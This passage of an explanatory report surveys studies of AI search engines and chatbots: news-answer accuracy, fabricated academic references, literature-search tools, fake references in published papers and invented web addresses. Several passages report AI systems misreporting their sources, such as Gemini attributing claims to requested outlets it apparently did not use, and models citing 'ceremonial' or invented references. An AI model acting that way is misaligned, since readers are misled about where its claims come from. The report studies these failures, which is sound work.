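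Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not reliably improve accuracy. *Time*, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the engines identified most accurately. But ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner also had a deal with OpenAI, and it gave no URL for that one.

### Why the task is harder than it looks

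AI search engines probably make these errors partly because of how they search. Given three sentences from a story about a school closure, the model may search for something like "mayor defends school closures", which loses the exact wording. If the system retrieves passages by closeness of meaning, it will also find other outlets' coverage of the mayor's speech, and closeness of meaning does little to distinguish the excerpt's source from the rest. A conventional search engine such as Google can find the source of a pasted sentence by matching its exact sequence of words, which may occur on only one page.

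This is an inference from how such systems generally work, since the Tow Center could observe the engines only from outside. It fits some failures better than others. A search by meaning would be expected to confuse two reports of the same speech, but not to name the right article and attach a dead link.

The researchers kept only excerpts that Google could find, so Google's success rate was 100% by design. The test shows that AI engines failed on a task that ordinary search could do, but not how much better Google would be on excerpts chosen at random. The researchers also ran each query only once, and they warn that the same prompts would probably produce different outputs if run again.

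Most importantly, the test measured whether engines could identify the article an excerpt came from, not whether they could answer questions about the news. An engine could fail to trace any of the excerpts and still explain correctly why a prime minister resigned, or identify every article and still misreport what the articles said.

### Journalists grade answers to news questions

Later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC that was closer to ordinary use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not pick them to cause mistakes.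 Broadcasters that normally blocked the assistants lifted their blocks during the test, which removed one of the complications in the Tow Center's results.

Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a slant that the source did not have) and context. For each criterion they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An accuracy issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

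Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and 31% had a significant sourcing issue. This table gives the shares by assistant, with the sourcing and factual columns calculated from the published counts.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing issues | Some sourcing issues | Significant factual issues | Any significant issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 35% | 20% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 23% | 18% | 37% |
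| Perplexity | 15% | 29% | 16% | 30% |
| Gemini | 72% | 13% | 14% | 76% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest significant factual issues. The factual column excludes direct quotations, on which Gemini did worst. With quotations included, all four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. An assistant's sourcing rate is therefore a poor guide to how often its facts are wrong, even when the same journalists grade the same answers.

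Gemini produced a quarter of the answers but 57% of the significant sourcing issues. Without it, the overall rate of these issues would be 18% instead of 31%.

The sourcing category also covers answers with no links at all, so 31% is not a rate of unsupported citations. Gemini gave no links in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it attributed claims to a source wrongly or in a way nobody could check, for example by writing "according to CBC News" above a list of links that did not include CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The test may have encouraged such attributions, since every question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". The EBU suspects that Gemini claimed to use the requested sources without doing so. People who ask a question without that request may see fewer of these attributions.

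The other assistants also had sourcing problems. ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but cited an SRF article reporting that the EU was reluctant to criticise the country. Perplexity's answer about the Gulf of Mexico listed nine links to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one to a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also invented links, some of them to the broadcasters' own sites.

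Outdated information was among the most common factual problems. In late May 2025, weeks after the election of Leo XIV, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

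The graders had a stake in the results. They worked for broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and the EBU was campaigning for tighter enforcement of the rules on AI companies. Hiding the assistants' names kept graders from favoring one over another, but they could still have graded all of them too strictly. Each broadcaster's project team did recheck every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, which would have removed false alarms but done less to find serious problems the journalist had missed.

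The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions broadcasters added. A few months earlier, Copilot had declined more than half of the Tow Center's excerpts, so an assistant's high refusal rate on one task evidently does not carry over to another.

### Changes between rounds

The BBC had run a smaller study of the same four assistants in December 2024, so its own results can be compared over six months. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237), a drop that is unlikely to be chance. Significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of this size. Significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini.

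Two changes in method bias the comparison between rounds in opposite directions. Questions for the second round had to be set further in advance, so they probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. This would make the improvement look larger than it was. But the BBC used paid or business versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which could hide some progress.

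The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's article on the EBU's July 2026 call for stricter AI governance, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still cited the October 2025 figures. The Tow Center's test followed up on a November 2024 study of ChatGPT alone, which had found similar problems. The models in both 2025 studies are now well out of date.

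Newer studies by other groups use different methods, and their results appear to differ widely. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting. The best systems chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that leading models can find new facts, but a model can pick an answer from a list that it might not have produced unaided. The scores also don't measure whether the cited pages support the answers.

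A Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026). This is compatible with the multiple-choice result because a written answer contains many claims, any of which could be wrong, while a multiple-choice answer makes only one. Elections may also be a harder subject than the day's news in general.

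The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions on civic topics every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably but sometimes presented outdated facts as current and were inconsistent in attributing information to sources. Several models also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, much as the legal tools sometimes relied on the law of the wrong jurisdiction.

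Chatbots may make some errors about recent events because they never search the web. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) discusses this problem after *Wired* asked several chatbots about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and some gave wildly inaccurate answers.

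## Academic references from chatbots and literature search tools

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics without a search tool, then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

Newer models still fabricate references when they write from memory. Tools that search a literature database mostly avoid this, but they can return irrelevant papers, miss important ones or give a different list each time.

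### Three audits of references written from memory

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. Some prompts asked for "recent and influential" work and others for "seminal and foundational" work. Naser looked up each of the 69,557 references in three databases and scored the best match out of 100, with the title counting for 60 points and the authors and year for 20 each. References scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated.

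*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. The prompt named an example paper and told the model to supply exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, without explanations or apologies. The team's software, CiteVerifier, then searched for each title in a computer science bibliography, on Google Scholar and on the wider web. It rejected a reference if the closest title it found was less than about 90% similar.

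For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. They searched four indexes for each title the models gave and checked close matches by hand. The newest models they tested dated from May 2026.

| Audit | Task | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
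|---|---|---|---|
| Four academic fields, 10 models | List references on a topic | GPT-5-mini, 11% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 57% |
| Computer science, 13 models | List exactly 10, 20 or 30 references | DeepSeek V3.1, 14% | Hunyuan-A13B, 95% |
| Biomedicine, 26 models | Supply one missing reference | Claude Opus 4.8, 10% | Ministral 3B, 98% |

The first two rows give shares of references, and the third gives shares of responses, including those in which the model declined to answer.

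Two models were tested in both of the first two audits, and neither audit was harder for both models. DeepSeek V3.1 had a hallucination rate of 29% in Naser's audit and 14% in the computer science audit, while Llama 4 Maverick had rates of 34% and 46%.

The matching rule accounts for some of the difference. When Naser used a looser cutoff of 65 points, the overall rate fell from 42% to 17%, and the rates for individual models ranged from 9% to 24%. The lower rate is probably closer to the true rate of fabrication, because when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 existed. The rates under the stricter cutoff therefore include many real works with wrong details. The looser cutoff also changes how the models rank. Kimi K2.5 falls from sixth place to last, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.76.

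Fabrication rates also depend on whether models decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the biomedical audit, but it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, 21% of its responses were fabricated, compared with 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that almost always answered. The computer science prompt did not allow models to decline or give a shorter list, so the rates from that audit partly reflect how models behave when a user insists on a fixed number of references.

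Naser also asked the models the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that prompts cause this kind of hallucination and that models have no intrinsic tendency towards it. The result shows that people can avoid fabricated references by not asking for any, but a model that gives no references can still make false claims. The result also has little bearing on research tools, which cite sources by design.

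### What separates low rates from high ones

Larger models usually do better than smaller ones from the same family. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini had a hallucination rate of 11%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano had a rate of 23%. In the biomedical audit, Llama 4 Maverick named a real paper with a working identifier in 37% of responses, compared with 2% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Newer models are not always better. In Naser's audit, the rate rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. Models with publicly released weights did almost the same as those without.

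Models also do better on literature that their training data covers well. Naser's rates ranged from 27% in language processing and AI, where much of the research is free online, to 50% in structural engineering, where much of it is behind paywalls. Xu and colleagues found that rates also varied within computer science, from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. The rate for DeepSeek, the best model in their audit, ranged from 3% in computer vision to 53% in a miscellaneous category. In artificial intelligence, every reference from Grok 4 Fast was invalid, mostly because the model had combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt.

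Chatbots are less reliable when citing recent work than older work. All ten models in Naser's study did worse when asked for recent references than for seminal ones, with hallucination rates of 74% and 55% respectively. Both figures are above the study's overall rate of 42%, so they can't cover all its references, and the direction of the gap is better evidence than its size. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Some of the models finished training before most 2025 papers existed. But models choose the dates on the references they invent, so these figures also reflect a tendency to give invented references recent dates.

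The simplest explanation is that a model can reproduce a reference reliably only if the reference appeared many times in its training data. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), earlier research found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a work's citation count, so each tenfold increase in citations brings a similar gain. This may help explain why GPT-5-mini did so well. Half of its verified references had more than 1,000 citations, and it gave about half as many references as most other models. A short list of famous papers is easier to get right, but less useful to a researcher who already knows them.

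Chatbots often get details wrong even when they cite a real paper. In the biomedical audit, references to real papers with a working identifier gave the right journal 97% of the time and the right year 96% of the time, but the right author list only 52% of the time. The models usually kept the first author and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each identified a real paper in about 77% of responses, but Opus got the authors right in 79% of those references and Sonnet in 29%. No model gave an entirely correct reference in more than 55% of its responses.

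### What changes when a model can look references up

Xu and colleagues also turned on search and a setting that makes models reason step by step. The average rate rose slightly, from 53% to 55%, and GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. This is weak evidence that search doesn't help, because the researchers set both options through a third-party service that may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

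Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, ran a better-controlled comparison of three ways for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find full references from vague descriptions. He wrote descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025" for 104 computer science papers from the bibliography DBLP, and averaged the results over three experiments.

| Result | Web search | DBLP search, model writes the reference | DBLP search, software copies the record |
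|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28% | 47% | 83% |
| Wrong paper | 19% | 15% | 16% |
| Not found | 30% | 1% | 2% |
| Details missing | 16% | 37% | 0% |
| Details false | 7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, for example turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". It also made up page numbers it could not find. Searching DBLP eliminated these errors, but the model still left out details when it wrote the reference itself. In the third method, the model only chose a record and ordinary software copied it into a file, so the model could no longer alter the details, but it could still choose the wrong paper.

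The comparison favours DBLP because every target paper came from DBLP. DBLP would be less help to a researcher looking for a book, a government report or a paper in another field. The result still shows that finding a reference and writing it down are separate sources of error, and that software can remove most of the errors in writing it down.

Ordinary chatbot use falls between recalling references from memory and looking them up under controlled conditions. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) reports that the default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7%) when asked questions based on orthopaedic guidelines, and that fewer than half were correct in every detail. An earlier study of GPT-4o mini, also based on an orthopaedic guideline, found a fabrication rate of 8%, but the prompts and browsing conditions differed, so the two rates are weak evidence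 of whether chatbots have improved.

### Tests of literature search tools

Dedicated literature tools start from a collection of real papers. One is OpenScholar, which Asai and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026. According to *Eliot* (2026), it retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers and writes a long answer with citations. *Eliot* also describes several commercial tools. Elicit helps with the stages of a systematic review, a study that tries to gather all the evidence on a question. Consensus summarises papers and shows how far they agree. Scite labels each citation of a paper as supporting, disputing or only mentioning it.

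Literature search tools match queries against existing records, so checking whether the papers they return are real is a weak test. It is more useful to check whether the papers are relevant, which relevant papers are missing, and whether the summary is accurate. OpenScholar, for instance, cannot retrieve passages from paywalled papers, even important ones.

*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the articles that six tools returned existed and were relevant. Thirteen librarians asked for articles on two medical topics, then repeatedly asked for more. The study appeared in October 2026, but the librarians ran the searches in August and September 2024, so the rates describe old versions of the tools. This table gives the share of citations that could not be matched to any source.

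| Tool | All citations | Counting each citation once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity | 3% | 7% |
| Claude | 27% | 40% |
| Copilot | 42% | 73% |
| Gemini | 63% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 71% | 81% |

The first column estimates the share of fake citations among those a user sees, and the second estimates the share of fakes in the combined list. The rates in the second column are higher because the tools repeated real references more often than invented ones. OpenEvidence, a medical tool, and Perplexity are built around search. Copilot could also search the web but still invented references, so a search function evidently does not guarantee real ones. At least 78% of each tool's real articles were relevant, and all the invented ones had relevant titles, so a title that fits the topic is no evidence that an article exists.

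In a test of newer tools, however, a general chatbot did well. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina et al., 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, with web search available, to Elicit, Consensus, Scite and the medical database PubMed. The searches covered four topics in cardiac resynchronisation therapy, which uses a pacemaker to coordinate the heart's contractions. Three experts rated the articles without knowing which tool had found them. A median of 90% of ChatGPT-5's articles were relevant, compared with 20% of Scite's. ChatGPT-5 was also the best at finding the articles that the experts considered most important.

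ChatGPT-5 had some help because only its prompts asked for ten scientific references. The researchers also used free versions, covered a single area of medicine, and ran each prompt only once. ChatGPT-5 still invented references when asked for long lists on emerging topics.

The main scores measure how many of a tool's articles were useful, not how many useful articles it missed. The researchers also collected the 59 main studies from four published systematic reviews, and 26 of them appeared in none of the five tools' results. Each search covered only the top ten results, so some omissions were inevitable, but a clinician who relied on these lists would still have missed much of the evidence that human reviewers used.

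A tool can also find studies that people miss. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* reports that Elicit found additional eligible studies for all four reviews the researchers tried to reproduce. The researchers recommend Elicit for preliminary searches but do not think it can replace traditional ones.

A research tool can cite real papers and still summarise them poorly. A test of Consensus published by McGill University found no invented citations, but the tool's coloured summary bar often did not match the text beside it. When asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, Consensus wrote that there was not enough evidence in humans, while its bar gave a misleading impression of the research.

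*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a similar problem with reviews of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with thunderstorms in north-western Europe. The paper compares the output of AI tools with a benchmark of 102 articles. The tools overstated how much researchers agreed, and one described the plume in a way that did not match the original definition, even though several of the articles had used that definition. The tool with the longest reference list included all 18 substantial articles, but only because it left almost nothing out.

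### Identical searches, different results

A systematic review has to describe its search so that others can repeat it, and AI tools make this difficult. Leon and Kudelka tested four of them in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (2026), asking for up to 20 papers per search and comparing the results with a list that librarians had compiled from three databases. They did 16 runs, some with a plain-language request and others with a Boolean query, which joins exact search terms with words such as AND and OR.

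The ordinary requests often returned too few papers, included faulty references and overlapped little with the librarians' list. Boolean queries produced more references that the researchers could trace, but the set of papers still changed when the researchers repeated a run. A reader may therefore be unable to reproduce a list even if every reference in it is correct.

Ettien and colleagues found similar variation when several librarians used the same tool at the same time, with most tools giving them very different citations. PubMed, by contrast, gives the same results to everyone who enters the same query on the same day. The variation probably has several causes. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may write different queries each time, and web indexes also change. This hardly matters to someone who needs two good papers, but it matters for a systematic review because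 one run returns only some of the papers the tool could have found.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Some invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, checked about 97 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

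Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and estimated a much larger number, 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. They searched indexes for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers, and three preprint repositories. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, so they took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% in SSRN (social science and law). The estimate for the full year assumes the trend continued to December.

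The two studies reached different results even where they overlap. According to HealthDay, the *Lancet* team found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At the study's average of 39 references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central a few months earlier.

The *Lancet* figure is probably too low. In their later audit of 26 models, Topaz and colleagues write that the references they had flagged had invented titles and identifiers that led to unrelated papers. If their method relied on that mismatch, it would have missed invented references that had no identifier. The larger estimate doesn't require proof that any particular reference is fake, but it includes the effect of anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. Zhao and colleagues consider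 it a lower bound because their matching tolerated spelling and formatting errors.

Both shares are far below the rates in the audits of models, mainly because the denominators differ. An audit counts only references that a model wrote, while a published paper also contains references that its authors found themselves. Authors also delete some of the fakes. If 5% of the references in new papers came from a chatbot, the chatbot fabricated 20% of them, and authors caught four fakes out of five, the published share would be 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.2%. A chatbot that fabricated 40% would produce the same share if authors caught nine out of ten.

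Nobody can work out a tool's error rate from the share of published papers with invalid references, because papers seldom record which model, if any, suggested a reference, and people fabricate references too. The *Lancet* letter lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct among the possible causes. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 computer science papers and found invalid references in about 0.9% of those from 2020 to 2024, a period that began well before ChatGPT's release. The share rose to 1.6% in 2025. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because the "cite" button on a conference website supplied it.

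Language models are still the most likely cause of the recent rise. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI. The fake references were also spread thinly across many papers, as one would expect if authors accepted a chatbot's list and missed one or two bad entries. The increase was steepest from mid-2024, when chatbots with search were spreading, but more people may have been using chatbots to find references by then, so the timing doesn't show that search made fabrication worse.

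Peer review catches few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication and found that 85% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of the 30 reviewers who responded did not check references thoroughly.

### How far to trust software that detects fake references

CiteVerifier was much more reliable at detecting invalid references in chatbot output than in published papers. Xu and colleagues examined 400 of the chatbot-written references it had rejected and found that 98% were invalid. In published papers, it flagged 2,530 references, but only 739 of them (29%) were invalid. The rest were real papers, websites and other legitimate sources.

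The difference in how often automatic flags were correct comes mainly from how common fake references are. About half of the chatbots' references were invalid, compared with fewer than one in 2,000 in the published papers. When fakes are that rare, even a tiny error rate on real references produces more false alarms than true ones. Sixteen assistants needed about a month to separate the two. An editor who rejected papers based only on an automatic flag would mostly reject the work of honest authors.

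Citation-checking software can also create the errors it reports. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an audit of 50 survey papers on language models, whose first version reported that 17% of the citations could not be traced. The program had extracted the references from PDF files, where missing spaces broke some identifiers and fragments of tables looked like references to works that could not be found. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, reduce the risk of false accusations by counting only references to nonexistent works and references with substantially wrong author lists. This narrow definition excludes lesser errors, some of which may also come from a language model.

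Language models are poor substitutes for a database when checking references. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with search switched on through the same third-party service. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. An average this far below chance suggests that the test contained many misleading entries, such as obscure real papers and slightly altered famous ones, which are also the cases where an editor would most want help.

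Naser tried to detect hallucinated references from their wording alone, using clues such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. The best program classified 79% of the references correctly. If it made mistakes equally often on real and fake references, it would wrongly flag about 209 real ones in a published set of 1,000 references with three fakes. It would be more useful for deciding which of a chatbot's references to look up first.

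Agreement between models is a stronger clue. Naser could match only 17% of the titles that a single model suggested, but 96% of those that at least three suggested. Models tend to agree on famous papers, though, so keeping only these references would discard many real but obscure ones.

Looking a work up in a database is still the best way to check that it exists, but databases are becoming less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Xu and colleagues found a published reference to a paper that seems to exist only in such entries. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference would pass their check once enough authors had copied it.

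## Web addresses that never existed

The Tow Center's news test counted invented web addresses together with real ones whose pages had since moved or disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to separate the two by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. For ten research tools, they estimate that 3% to 13% of cited addresses never existed. But the archive is missing many pages that did exist, and for some of the tools those gaps could explain the whole rate.

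### Telling invented addresses from dead ones

The researchers' software requests each address and reads the server's status code. A code of 200 means that the page loaded, 404 that the server has no such page, and 403 that the server refused access. The researchers count an address as *non-resolving* if the server fails to answer or returns any error other than 403. They exclude 403 because academic publishers often block automated requests for pages that people can open.

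The software then looks up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the address is *stale*. If the archive has no copy, the researchers call the address *hallucinated*. Suppose a tool cites a hospital's page on migraine drugs and the link returns a 404. If the hospital redesigned its website last year, the archive may well have an older copy, making the address stale. If the model guessed the last part of the address, the archive should have no copy.

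Rao and colleagues applied this method to DRBench, a set of 100 demanding research tasks in Chinese and English. They analysed existing reports from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, out of 23 systems whose reports DRBench's makers had collected. The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number probably includes systems that Rao and colleagues left out. They also put questions from ExpertQA, a collection of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields, to three newer search-augmented models, which produced another 168,021 addresses.

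The excluded systems include three for which the check labelled every address hallucinated. The paper takes this as a sign that the three had not really searched the web, which would be a reason to report them. But the check also failed to record whether their pages loaded, so the 100% figures may only reflect a fault in the data.

### Rates for ten tools

This table gives the DRBench results as shares of each tool's distinct addresses. It marks the two deep research agents, and the other eight tools are search-augmented models.

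| Tool | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (agent) | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
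| GPT-4o mini Search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (agent) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

All ten are old by now. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation lists the two GPT-4o search models as shut down in July 2026.

The two agents had a pooled hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. But Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, so the pooled rate mostly reflects that agent's performance. Google's agent had nearly three times the hallucination rate of the same Gemini model with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than all four of the company's search-augmented models. The study covered only two agents, and their results point in opposite directions, so it is weak evidence that researching in many steps makes a model invent addresses.

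The agents also cite far more pages, which affects how many hallucinated addresses a reader finds in each report. Reports from Google's agent averaged 113 addresses, of which about 15 would be hallucinated at its measured rate. Reports from OpenAI's agent averaged 41, of which one or two would be hallucinated.

The paper's 95% confidence interval for Google's agent runs from 12.7% to 13.9%. The true uncertainty is wider, because the 11,309 addresses come from only 100 reports and errors tend to cluster within a report. Even so, it is unlikely to explain the gap of almost ten points between the two agents.

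Rao and colleagues suspect that a model writing a long report blends the patterns of the addresses it has retrieved. Many websites build addresses from a section name, a date and the words of a headline, so a model can compose a plausible one for an article that doesn't exist. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has opened. Both explanations are guesses, since the researchers could not examine how either product works internally.

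### What an absence of stale links suggests

Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. Search engine indexes don't update immediately when pages disappear, so a tool that copies addresses from search results should sometimes cite a page that has gone. A few stale links are therefore a sign that a tool retrieved its sources.

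The four search-augmented OpenAI models had no stale links. About 109 of their 1,421 addresses did not resolve, and the check found no archived copy of any of them. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because even at the 1% stale rate of Google's search-augmented models, about 14 of the addresses would have been stale. Rao and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with models writing addresses without relying on the search results, though they cannot confirm this from outside.

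A fault in the lookup could produce the same pattern. Some tools add a tag to the end of every link so that websites can see where their visitors come from, and the archive may have the page only under its untagged address. *Characterizing "Permanently Dead" Links on Wikipedia* (Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha, 2022) found that many of the addresses missing from the archive had several such extra parameters. If OpenAI's models tagged their links, every page that had gone offline could look invented. Repeating the lookup with any tags removed would show whether this had happened.

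### Dead links by academic field

In the ExpertQA results, 8.2% of web addresses did not resolve. This rate includes both hallucinated and stale addresses. It varied by subject, and this table gives the rates for some of the 32 fields.

| Field | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.7% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Classical studies | 13.8% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 11.1% |
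| Healthcare and medicine | 7.1% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Psychology | 8.6% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| History | 10.1% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| Engineering and technology | 7.2% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Business | 6.6% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| All fields | 8.5% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 8.2% |

Most of the problem in medicine comes from Claude, whose rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. The paper describes medicine as consistently problematic for all three models, but GPT-5.1's rate there is below its own average, and Gemini's is only about a point above its average. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical websites change often as guidelines are revised, but that should affect all three models. The field is little help in predicting how many links will be dead unless the reader also knows which tool found them.

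These rates are also weaker evidence about citations than they appear to be, because the researchers took the ExpertQA addresses from the records of the models' search tools instead of from the answers. An address that a model made up while writing its answer would not appear in those records. For GPT-5.1, they used a list that, according to OpenAI, includes every page the model consulted, which is often more than it cites. This probably helps explain why GPT-5.1 had 46 addresses per question. The differences between fields are therefore mainly evidence of how often search tools return pages that fail to load.

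### Are the rates lower bounds?

Gaps in the archive raise the hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues call conservative lower bounds, because they label a real page "hallucinated" if it went offline before anyone archived it. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but elsewhere they get the direction backwards, arguing that incomplete coverage makes hallucinated addresses look stale, which a missing copy cannot do.

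The Wayback Machine's coverage has substantial gaps. Nyayachavadi and colleagues examined 10,000 links that people had added to Wikipedia and that a maintenance program had marked as permanently dead. The Wayback Machine had no copy of 1,982 of them. Rao and colleagues' rule would count any of those that still failed to load as hallucinated, although no language model was involved. Some were human typing errors, and the sample overstates how often the archive lacks a copy because it contains only links for which the program had already failed to find a usable one. For another 1,082 links, the archive had a good copy, but the program missed it because its request timed out.

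The Internet Archive's coverage may be getting worse. Lozo (2026) reports that 241 sites, including *The New York Times* and *USA Today*, now refuse its crawler, partly to keep AI companies from training on saved articles. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) adds that Reddit blocks it too. *The Guardian* lets the crawler in but keeps its pages out of the interface that other software uses to query the archive. If an article on one of these sites moves, a check like this one may well misclassify its old address as one that never existed.

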